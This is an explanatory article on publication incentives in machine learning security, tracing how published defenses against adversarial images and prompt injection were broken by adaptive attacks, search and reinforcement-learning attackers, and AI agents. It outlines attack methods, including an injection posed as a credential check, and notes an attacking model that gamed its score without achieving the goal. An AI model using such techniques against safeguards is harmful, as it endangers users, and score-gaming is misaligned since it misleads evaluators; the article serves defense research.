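# Publication incentives and the practice of breaking other researchers' defenses in machine learning security

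## How defenses are proposed, published and broken

Machine learning security is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail and how to prevent it. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Models sort images, filter spam, answer questions and operate other software, and most of these uses give somebody a reason to interfere. A spammer, for example, wants junk mail to reach the inbox. An attack is a method for making a model fail, and a defense is a method meant to make a model resist deliberate misuse or manipulation.

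Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly designed attacks against recently published defenses and found that most of the defenses gave much less protection than originally reported. Some people in the field worry about how its incentives affect defense research. Zhang (2026), for example, argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them.

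### Two examples: an image classifier and a chatbot

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". An attacker can change the pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices, and the classifier will label the cat a dog. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted a paper by Cihang Xie and colleagues that proposed a defense. Before classifying a picture, their system resizes it by a random amount and adds a random blank border. An attacker cannot predict these random choices, so it should be hard to prepare pixel changes that still cause a misclassification.

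To test such a defense, researchers need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested this defense against an attacker who knows the whole classifier and the defense, but not the random choices made for a given picture. The attacker may change each color value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 8 steps out of 256, and tries to make the classifier give a wrong label. Without such limits the test would make little sense, since an attacker could swap the cat photo for a photo of a dog. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

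Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. A classifier *f* is robust on a picture *x* with true label *y* if *f*(*x′*) = *y* for every altered picture *x′* within a set distance *ε* of *x*. Researchers usually can't check every *x′*, so they run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

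That happened to the random resizing defense. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the classifier still correctly labeled 32.8% of the pictures it had labeled correctly before the attack. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead looked for pixel changes that work on average over fresh random patterns, and accuracy fell to 0%. This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets.

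The second common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Athalye and colleagues tried to make the classifier return a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any error, and succeeded on every attempt.

Researchers mostly use attack success rates for chatbots, where "correct label" has no clear meaning. Suppose a chatbot can read a user's messages and act on the user's behalf. In a prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in a message, hoping the chatbot will obey them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the chatbot to break its own rules. In the threat model for the injection, the stranger controls only the planted text and wants the chatbot to do something the user never asked for. The threat model must also specify whether the stranger can inspect the model's internals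 or see only its replies.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested it and a similar defense, Spotlighting, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In a static evaluation, which uses only a fixed set of previously collected attacks, attack success rates were as low as 1%. When a search program repeatedly rewrote the attacker's text in response to results, success rates rose above 95% for both defenses. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a credential check that the chatbot had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, because the chatbot treats the check as part of that request.

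### How conferences choose papers

Researchers usually announce a defense in a defense paper, whose main contribution is a method of protection, and submit it to a venue, a conference or journal that selects papers by peer review. The most prestigious venues in machine learning are conferences, the largest of which are ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

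All three conferences run on a fixed calendar. For its 2026 meeting, ICML set a submission deadline of January 28, gave reviewers four weeks from February 12, and scheduled decisions for April 30. The reviewers are volunteers, and many have submitted their own papers to the same conference. If a reviewer's reviews are late, NeurIPS (2026) temporarily withholds the reviews of that person's own paper. Authors at NeurIPS may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters but may not submit a revised paper. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, then makes the decision with a more senior chair.

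ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026). It accepted 5,355 papers, which was 27.4% of all submissions and 39% of those that remained until a decision.

Reviewers mostly judge a defense by the tests its own authors ran. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to open supplementary material such as source code, and a month with several papers to read leaves little time to write a new attack. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimated that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between fifty and a hundred defenses against adversarial examples. Carlini argued that there are too few specialists to review them all, so some flawed defenses are accepted because none of their reviewers could spot the flaw.

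The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading security conference, takes submissions twice a year. For its 2027 edition, USENIX plans to reject the weakest papers about six weeks after the deadline, give the remaining authors a week to reply to reviews, and announce decisions about fourteen weeks after the deadline. Some papers are accepted on condition that a "shepherd" approves small changes. Papers could also receive a major revision decision until USENIX dropped that option starting with the 2026 edition.

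The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading security conference, only accepts or rejects papers, and authors must wait a year after submitting a rejected paper before submitting it there again. The conference publishes a short statement with each accepted paper giving the reviewers' reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns, and the authors may publish a reply.

Security venues also set requirements that matter to anyone who later tests a defense. USENIX requires every paper on the security of machine learning to state a threat model, including who the attacker is and how practical the attack would be. It also requires authors to publicly release any code and data they can share as a condition of acceptance. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not make acceptance depend on it.

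Getting papers accepted matters a great deal to researchers' careers. Doctoral students in the field commonly build their dissertations from conference papers, and universities, companies and funders look at publication lists when they choose whom to hire or support. Some of this pressure was visible during the discussion period for ICLR 2026, when somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organizers traced many of the cases to people outside the ICLR community, but they also banned members of the community and rejected their papers.

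### How breaking became a practice

Reviewers rarely attack the defenses they read, so the serious test often comes after publication, from other researchers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) is an early systematic example. Many defenses had by then failed to classify adversarial examples correctly, so researchers had begun trying to detect and reject such examples instead. The paper tested all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose detectors, each against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

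One detector was a classifier of handwritten digits trained with an extra label, "adversarial". When the attacker did not know about the detector, it flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples. When the attacker targeted the modified classifier directly, every attempt succeeded, with pixel changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed without the detector. Of the ten methods, five gave no added protection against an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

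Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and found a flaw common among them, which they named obfuscated gradients. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each color value in the image, that shows how the model's error would change if that value changed slightly. The standard attack repeatedly computes the gradient and changes every value slightly in the direction that increases the error. If a defense makes the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, this attack fails to find adversarial examples. The measured robust accuracy is then high, even though they still exist and a better attack could find them.

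Defenses can spoil the gradient in several ways, and Athalye and colleagues had an answer to each:

- Some defenses include a step with no usable gradient, such as compressing the picture. A cleaning step *g* returns nearly the same picture it received, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The attacker runs the real step going forward and, when computing the gradient, pretends that *g* changed nothing.
- Some add randomness, as the resizing defense does. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
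- Some run the picture through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables or, again, substitutes a simpler step.

The table gives each defense's accuracy under its proposers' own attacks and under the new attacks. The rows use different image datasets and different limits on the attacker, so they are not comparable.

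| Defense | What it does | Proposers' test | Re-test by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains the model on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the picture or rebuilds it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
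| Random resizing and padding | Resizes the picture and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the picture toward what an image generator considers likely | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed thermometer encoding reported that an attack that didn't use the model's internals cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the full-access attack must have been missing inputs that would have fooled the model.

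Accounts of this study give different totals. It covered nine papers, all claiming protection against an attacker with full access to the model. It left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers without such access. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially, with a 45% success rate. The total in the paper's conclusion, seven of nine, includes the partial case. One of the nine was a detection method that its proposers did not intend as a defense.

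The remaining two papers held up. Both used forms of adversarial training, in which the model is trained to label adversarial examples correctly. Their claims were also more modest. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy under attack on small color photographs, where an undefended model gets about 95% right when not under attack.

Re-tests of this kind have continued. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) covered thirteen defenses, and a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues covered twelve defenses for language models. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four studies, so much of this checking has depended on a small group of people.

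### Attack papers and break papers

An attack paper's main contribution is a way to make a model or system fail. A break paper is an attack paper whose main result is that a specific published defense fails. The studies of 2017 and 2018 are break papers. Carlini and colleagues set a strict condition for counting an attack as a break: the attacker must stay within the threat model stated by the researchers who proposed the defense. If those researchers promised protection against changes up to a certain total size, measured in a certain way, then a successful attack using a differently measured change is useful research but does not break the defense.

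The distinction matters because the two kinds of paper may bring different rewards. A general attack can become a tool for the whole field. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, describes what happened to one such paper, which he wrote with Wagner. A European security conference rejected it, and reviewers found "no real insights" in it. Five years after publication it was, by Carlini's count, the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since the paper also defeated one published defense, but other researchers could use its attack on any image classifier. Carlini and Wagner used it against the ten detectors.

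A paper that breaks a defense starts from a narrower result than one that proposes a defense. If the defense is not widely used, few people need to know that it fails, unless the paper can draw a wider lesson, as Athalye and colleagues did with obfuscated gradients. ICML published that study, while the 2017 study of detectors appeared at a workshop. Venues leave some room for such work. NeurIPS invites in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods, and its handbook lists "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, with a warning that the bar is high.

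Statistics on the field tend not to separate papers that break a published defense from other attack papers. Zhang, for example, sorted cited papers by main contribution into "Attack", "Defense" and "Other", with no separate label for break papers. Such a count can show that a conference publishes many attacks, but not whether it would welcome a paper showing that last year's defense does not work.

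## How much work it takes to propose a defense and to break one

### Why one successful attack is enough

A defense paper makes a claim about every attack its threat model allows, while a break paper needs only one attack that works. If a paper reports a robust accuracy of *r* for an image classifier, it claims that the classifier's accuracy is at least *r* under every allowed attack. Anyone who finds an allowed attack that lowers accuracy well below *r* has refuted that claim. A single misclassified image is not enough, because a reported robust accuracy of 47% already means that the classifier gets about half the images wrong under attack.

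Tests can refute a claim that a defense is secure but cannot confirm it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why this is true of security in general. Calling a system secure means claiming that something bad will never happen to it, which nobody can observe. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but a year without one doesn't show that it is secure.

One successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is enough to protect a system. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was mainly interested in a less obvious consequence, that no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, meaning that any system without it is insecure. Refuting that claim would require a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen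 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are too weak, because a break-in could still come.

By this argument, people who propose a defense take a risk that their critics often avoid. Evidence can disprove the claim that a defense stops all allowed attacks, but it is much harder to disprove the claim that defenses of that type never work, because an unbroken defense may not have been tested by a good enough attacker. Herley also describes a ratchet, in which a new attack can justify adding a protective measure but no observation can justify dropping one. The list of tests that reviewers expect from a defense paper could grow in a similar way. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more optimistic about the same asymmetry, comparing security claims to scientific theories and mathematical theorems, which people improve by finding counterexamples.

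Some image defenses, known as certified defenses, are partly protected from later attacks by a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the label. Randomized smoothing, the best-known method, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the guaranteed size is usually smaller than a change people would notice, and the method needs a lot of extra computation. Adversarial training has held up without a proof, but according to the same paper it scales poorly to larger models, does not carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

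### How quickly attempts add up

Suppose each attack idea independently has a 5% chance of defeating a defense. The defense then survives *n* ideas with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for 5 ideas and 8% for 50. A team that tries five ideas before submitting its paper will usually see all five fail and conclude that the defense works. If other researchers then try 45 more, they have a 90% chance of breaking it.

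Real attempts to break a defense are not independent, because many ideas fail for the same reason. Obfuscated gradients, for example, stop every attack that simply follows the gradient, so five such failures are no more informative than one. Differences between defenses matter too. Suppose that one defense in ten has a flaw that half of all ideas would exploit, and that no idea works against the other nine. A random idea then defeats a random defense 5% of the time, but a defense survives 5 ideas with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.90. The probability of surviving 50 ideas is almost the same, so in this case a few good attempts are nearly as informative as many.

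Attackers also learn from failure, so their later ideas are better than their earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained a language model to attack a defense called Data Sentinel. The model's first attempts scored poorly, but after finding a few inputs that partly worked, it improved quickly and eventually found one that exploited details of the defense. Researchers who propose a defense tend to start with the attacks they had in mind while designing it, which are the ones most likely to fail.

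An attack that works only some of the time can still succeed if the attacker repeats it. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini said that the best image defenses reach perhaps 70% accuracy under attack, which researchers count as progress, but that an attacker then needs about four tries. If each try independently succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of four succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

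### The honeypot defense

The best record of how long a break takes comes from Carlini (2020), *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. Shawn Shan and colleagues had proposed the defense in a paper for CCS 2020, a leading security conference. During training they plant a weakness in the classifier, so that adding a certain pattern to any picture causes a predictable mistake. An attacker searching for pixel changes that fool the classifier should tend to find this easy weakness. The changed picture then produces internal activity similar to that of the planted pattern, and the defense rejects any picture whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

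Shan's team measured the detector by its AUC, a score of how well it separates adversarial examples from ordinary pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. They reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, which could change the pixels 6.3 times as much.

Carlini's first attack looked for pixel changes that fooled the classifier while keeping the similarity low. It gave the two goals fixed weights and cut the AUC to 0.46. A second version worked on whichever goal the picture did not yet meet and cut the AUC to 0.02, a level at which the detector rates adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary pictures. Both attacks used mostly existing methods. Shan's team had tried the first formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

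Carlini recorded every keystroke while breaking one defense, which took two and a half hours from first inspecting the code to the final break. Carlini called this "not an atypical amount of time". The individual attacks in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues took similarly long, although its four authors needed two months to cover thirteen defenses. Some breaks are even simpler. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) defeated the defense in a paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy three times, changing one line of code each time.

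Building a defense usually takes months. The proposers need an idea, and they have to train many versions of the model, run existing attacks, compare the results with earlier defenses, write the paper and answer reviewers. Carlini's two and a half hours is far less, but it doesn't include the years he had spent on such attacks beforehand. He also had early access to a working implementation, and researchers seldom report the hours they spend on attacks that fail.

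Carlini also did not test the final version of the defense, in which Shan's team added randomness and extra layers to stop the attack. He thought a break of this type taught little, because an attack that uses only ordinary gradient descent mostly shows that a particular idea does not work, while one that needs a new method can help people understand adversarial examples.

Researchers can get more from their work by attacking several defenses together. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defenses meant to stop people from retraining a model to make it harmful. They found that the defenses hide or misdirect the path to harmful behavior without removing the behavior, and they built one adaptive attack that defeats every type of mechanism they had identified. Finding a common weakness is harder than breaking a single defense, but afterwards each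 defense takes little work to break.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Breaking a defense takes more work when it protects a language model. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and see whether the change helps. Text has no such small steps, since even a one-word replacement can be a large change, so gradient methods are much less reliable. Nasr et al. write in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attacking these defenses has more in common with ordinary computer security, where experts often write an attack by hand for one particular target.

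Their study tested twelve defenses with four kinds of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose better words. The team used this method against only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they score well.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, using their results as feedback.
- Human attackers competed for prizes on a website, where they wrote text and watched how the defended system responded.

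The team chose attack methods to suit each defense, so no defense faced all four. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time against the reinforcement learning attack. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

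The table gives results for the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) works through simulated tasks while an attacker attempts prompt injections. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, both since superseded. The static column shows the success rate of one of the benchmark's own fixed attacks. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed with the defense in place.

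| Defense | What it does | Static attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
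| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The choice of model mattered about as much as the defense. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even without a defense, and the search attack never reached 90%. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini it lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

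All three specialized filters use the same basic design, but two of them roughly halved the number of tasks Gemini completed. Filters often mistake ordinary text for an attack. PIGuard looks like the most robust defense in the table, but an agent using it fails most of its tasks.

When the search succeeded against Gemini, it found a working text after a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. The limit was 800, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. But each round required a strong language model to write eight new candidates and another model to judge how close each came to working. For reinforcement learning, the team ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The attacking model was closed-source and had no safety training, and most university researchers could not obtain it.

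The human competition attracted more than 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge. People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it counts the whole crowd as one attacker. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

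Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge for MELON, for example, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini, compared with 11.1% when the defense was off. An average participant would therefore have found MELON quite effective. Participants didn't know whether a defense was in place, so they could not study its design first. In a separate test with the search attack and an open model, giving the attacker the paper and the code raised the success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

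Checking whether attacks had really succeeded also took work. The automatic grader made mistakes, so human judges decided appeals from competitors. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the attacking model sometimes found ways to earn a high score without achieving the attack's goal. Against one defense it learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to copy repeated text. A researcher who looked only at the score would have counted this as a break.

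The paper by Nasr and colleagues lists twelve contributors, with different people responsible for each kind of attack. The project was large compared with the afternoon Carlini spent on the honeypot defense, though it covered twelve defenses and several models. It left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that these defenses suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. The attacks' high success rates therefore apply to defenses that let the agent change its plan after reading untrusted text.

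### AI systems as attackers

If breaking defenses takes people a lot of work, language models might do it instead. An early test of this is *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023), which attacks an image defense that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. AI-Guardian depends on a secret. The operator stamps a hidden pattern on each picture, and the classifier is trained to give scrambled labels for stamped pictures, which the operator then unscrambles. Someone who doesn't know the secret should be unable to fool the whole system.

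Carlini recovered AI-Guardian's secret by sending pictures to the defended classifier and studying its answers. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 98% to 8%, and its proposers acknowledged that the attack worked. GPT-4 wrote the attack code from Carlini's written instructions, and he corrected some simple bugs by hand. The ideas were all his, including several that failed. He had no doubt that writing the code himself would have been faster. GPT-4 was familiar with every common attack and wrote routine code quickly, but it did not request help when it was stuck and kept repeating mistakes he had already corrected.

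Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could carry out an entire attack. Each agent received the code of an image defense and 1,000 pictures, which it had to alter within a set limit. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

To collect the defenses, the team started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defenses with public code. They could not get most of that code to run even after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course, which have short, clean code.

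The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. The cheapest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 13% of the real defenses and 75% of the course exercises. That is about $4 for each real defense broken, not counting the labor of preparing the benchmark.

The best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, getting the defense to run in a form the attack could use. In 9 cases it could not obtain a gradient, and in the other 11 it obtained one but could not turn it into a successful attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Messy or outdated code provided much of the protection for these defenses, and it would not stop a patient attacker. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a success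 on the benchmark does not prove that the original defense fails.

Newer models did better. In the ICML version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and that all the agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Agents have become much better at programming since these 2025 models, so the results probably understate what agents could do now.

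The work needed to break a defense matters less if nobody will publish the result. Carlini and colleagues observe that academics do not usually consider breaking one defense a research contribution. Cheap agents could help with the repetitive work in a study of many defenses, but somebody still has to notice what the failures have in common.

Work from 2026 has moved from breaking one defense at a time to improving the attacks themselves. *Claudini* gave agents 33 published attack algorithms for language models and had them repeatedly write and test new ones, building on the results. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of harmful requests that the agents had not seen during development, compared with 48% for the best published one. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, it succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published one. The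 agents had developed their algorithm on other models and for another task, though Nasr and colleagues had already defeated MetaSecAlign in a different test.

Most of the gains came from combining and tuning old methods, and new ideas were rare. The agents did much worse when they started with only one published attack instead of 33, so their success depended on years of earlier work by people, including papers that reviewers may not have valued much. The algorithms need full access to a model's internals, so attackers could not run them directly against most commercial systems.

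The attack in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not need this access. A program has a language model write an injection, counts how often it succeeds, and uses the count to write a better one. It needs only a few attempts and no information about which defense is in place. *AutoDojo* tested ten defenses with five language models. PIGuard stopped every static attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, but *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time.

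Ma and colleagues criticize *The Attacker Moves Second* for often relying on human help to generate attacks, which makes the study hard to repeat or extend. The criticism is fair for the study's competition, but its search attack ran without human guidance once set up. The cheaper method also finds fewer successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard with Gemini and 49% with GPT-5 Mini. The models and tasks differ, so these figures only roughly indicate how much a larger budget helps.

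These results weaken the 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning for each defense. They had good evidence at the time, since a standard set of automatic attacks had left one image defense with 19% accuracy and their own attack reduced it to zero. But those automatic attacks could not redesign themselves after a failure. A language model can read the result, guess why an attempt failed and try something else.

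In Ma and colleagues' study, five defenses kept the static attack's success rate close to zero on GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attack had some success against all of them except Progent, which limits the agent to actions that follow from the user's request. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever a message says, because the defense then has no clear request to compare the agent's actions with.

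Progent's result is encouraging, but it shows only that an attack that took little work failed, and a better-funded team might still break the defense. Researchers who propose a defense can now at least run such an attack before they publish. *Claudini* argues that this should become the minimum standard for testing a defense.

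## How defenses are tested before publication

Before a conference accepts a defense, its authors can attack it themselves, and reviewers can check how well they did so. Automated attacks that need few resources make both jobs easier, but authors and reviewers also need a reason to do them well.

### Why authors gain little from a strong test

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini argued that researchers have no reason to try hard to break their own defense. If they spend six months building a defense and then break it, they have nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. A thorough test takes time and can only hurt their chances of publishing.

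This incentive could be large. Suppose that a strong test breaks 90% of new defenses and that reviewers accept half of the papers on defenses that survive. Researchers who run the test and drop any defense that fails it then get a paper 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5). Suppose also that reviewers accept 25% of the papers with weak tests when they don't notice the weakness, which is close to ICLR's overall acceptance rate. To bring the chance of publishing with a weak test below 5%, reviewers would have to catch and reject more than 80% of weak tests, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%.

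These numbers are invented, and other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Change to the example | Chance of a paper after a strong test | Reviewers must catch more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% of weak tests |
| An early test leaves time to try a second idea | 9.5% | 62% |
| Conferences accept 10% of papers on defenses that failed their authors' own test | 14% | 44% |
| 30% of new defenses survive a strong test | 15% | 40% |
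| Half of new defenses survive a strong test | 25% | 0% |

Researchers have the strongest incentive to test their own defenses weakly when most defenses fail, which is also when testing matters most. Early testing helps because they can abandon a bad idea before spending months on it, and automated attacks should make early testing easier.

The calculation ignores any damage to the authors' reputation if someone else later breaks the defense. It is also too cynical in assuming that authors think only about acceptance. Carlini thought that authors have limited time and struggle to fit in strong attacks that nobody requires. He did not believe that anyone sets out to write a bad evaluation.

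Conferences could change the incentive by publishing more failures. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but its 2026 reviewing guidelines require them to be surprising and to change how researchers approach an important question. The guidelines also exclude results about "something few people would need or want". Researchers who broke their own new defense would rarely meet these requirements, since nobody else was using it and most defenses fail anyway. They would have to show that a popular idea behind the defense was wrong.

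Carlini also thought that reviewers encouraged authors to claim too much. In his experience, good papers that promised protection only under a restricted threat model had trouble getting accepted. Reviewers preferred papers that claimed high accuracy under every threat model, and he thought almost all of those were wrong. The NeurIPS handbook now asks reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations.

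### Thirteen defenses and their authors' own attacks

Despite these incentives, researchers began to attack their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether these tests were good enough.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each illustrating a different idea. If two defenses seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. Ten of the papers had included an adaptive attack, and the researchers who proposed the defenses had all released their code or supplied it on request. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, wrote down guesses about what the original test had missed, and built new attacks based on them.

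In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), Tramèr et al. substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they tested, and found that most added no robustness. Before publishing, they contacted the team behind each defense and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams replied, and all confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the defenses at random, so their results do not show that every defense from those years would fail. They did report every defense they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that held up.

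The table shows accuracy under attack for three of the defenses. All results are for small color photographs, in which the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 256.

| Defense | What it does | Proposers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer of the model | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 50.0% | 0.16% |
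| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, version 1 | Checks an ordinary classifier's label with a detector for that label | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, version 2 | Chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score | 55% | 37% |

Adversarial training alone gives more than 40% accuracy on the type of model used in the first four rows. Adding k-Winners-Take-All or ME-Net to an adversarially trained model therefore made it less robust, although both defenses had appeared to improve robustness in the original tests.

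Some authors tested a new defense with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, but did not adapt the attack to the new defense. The ME-Net paper used a 2018 method by Athalye and colleagues for attacking defenses that clean their inputs, but did not account for ME-Net's random choice of which pixels to delete. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random choices, which cut ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%.

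The k-Winners-Take-All defense deliberately makes a model's gradient useless to attackers. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, and a tiny change to the picture alters which values those are, so the model's output jumps around. The paper that introduced the defense tested it with gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the model. It described the second attack as the strongest available without access to the model's internals. Tramèr and colleagues found that such copies are often too different from the original for this attack to work well. Their own attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered versions of the picture at every step, which smoothed out the jumps.

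In other cases the attack had the wrong goal. An attacker changes a picture to increase a number called the loss, which should rise as the picture gets closer to fooling the system. In the first version of asymmetrical adversarial training, an attacker has to fool the classifier and then the one detector that checks the classifier's new label. The proposers' attack instead tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong labels, which wasted much of the small change it was allowed to make. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one wrong label at a time and kept the best result. They had expected this defense to survive, since its proposers "seemed to have done everything right".

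Another defense, from a paper called *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, rejects a picture that fails either of two checks. The classifier's answer must not change much when someone adds random noise, and it must not take too many steps to turn the picture into an adversarial example. The proposers combined four goals in one loss, which is hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues did something much simpler. They made an adversarial picture *x′* that the classifier labeled with high confidence and blended it with the original:

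*x*(α) = α*x′* + (1 − α)*x*

They then searched for a value of α that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on the small photographs, and the defense rejected none of the attacks.

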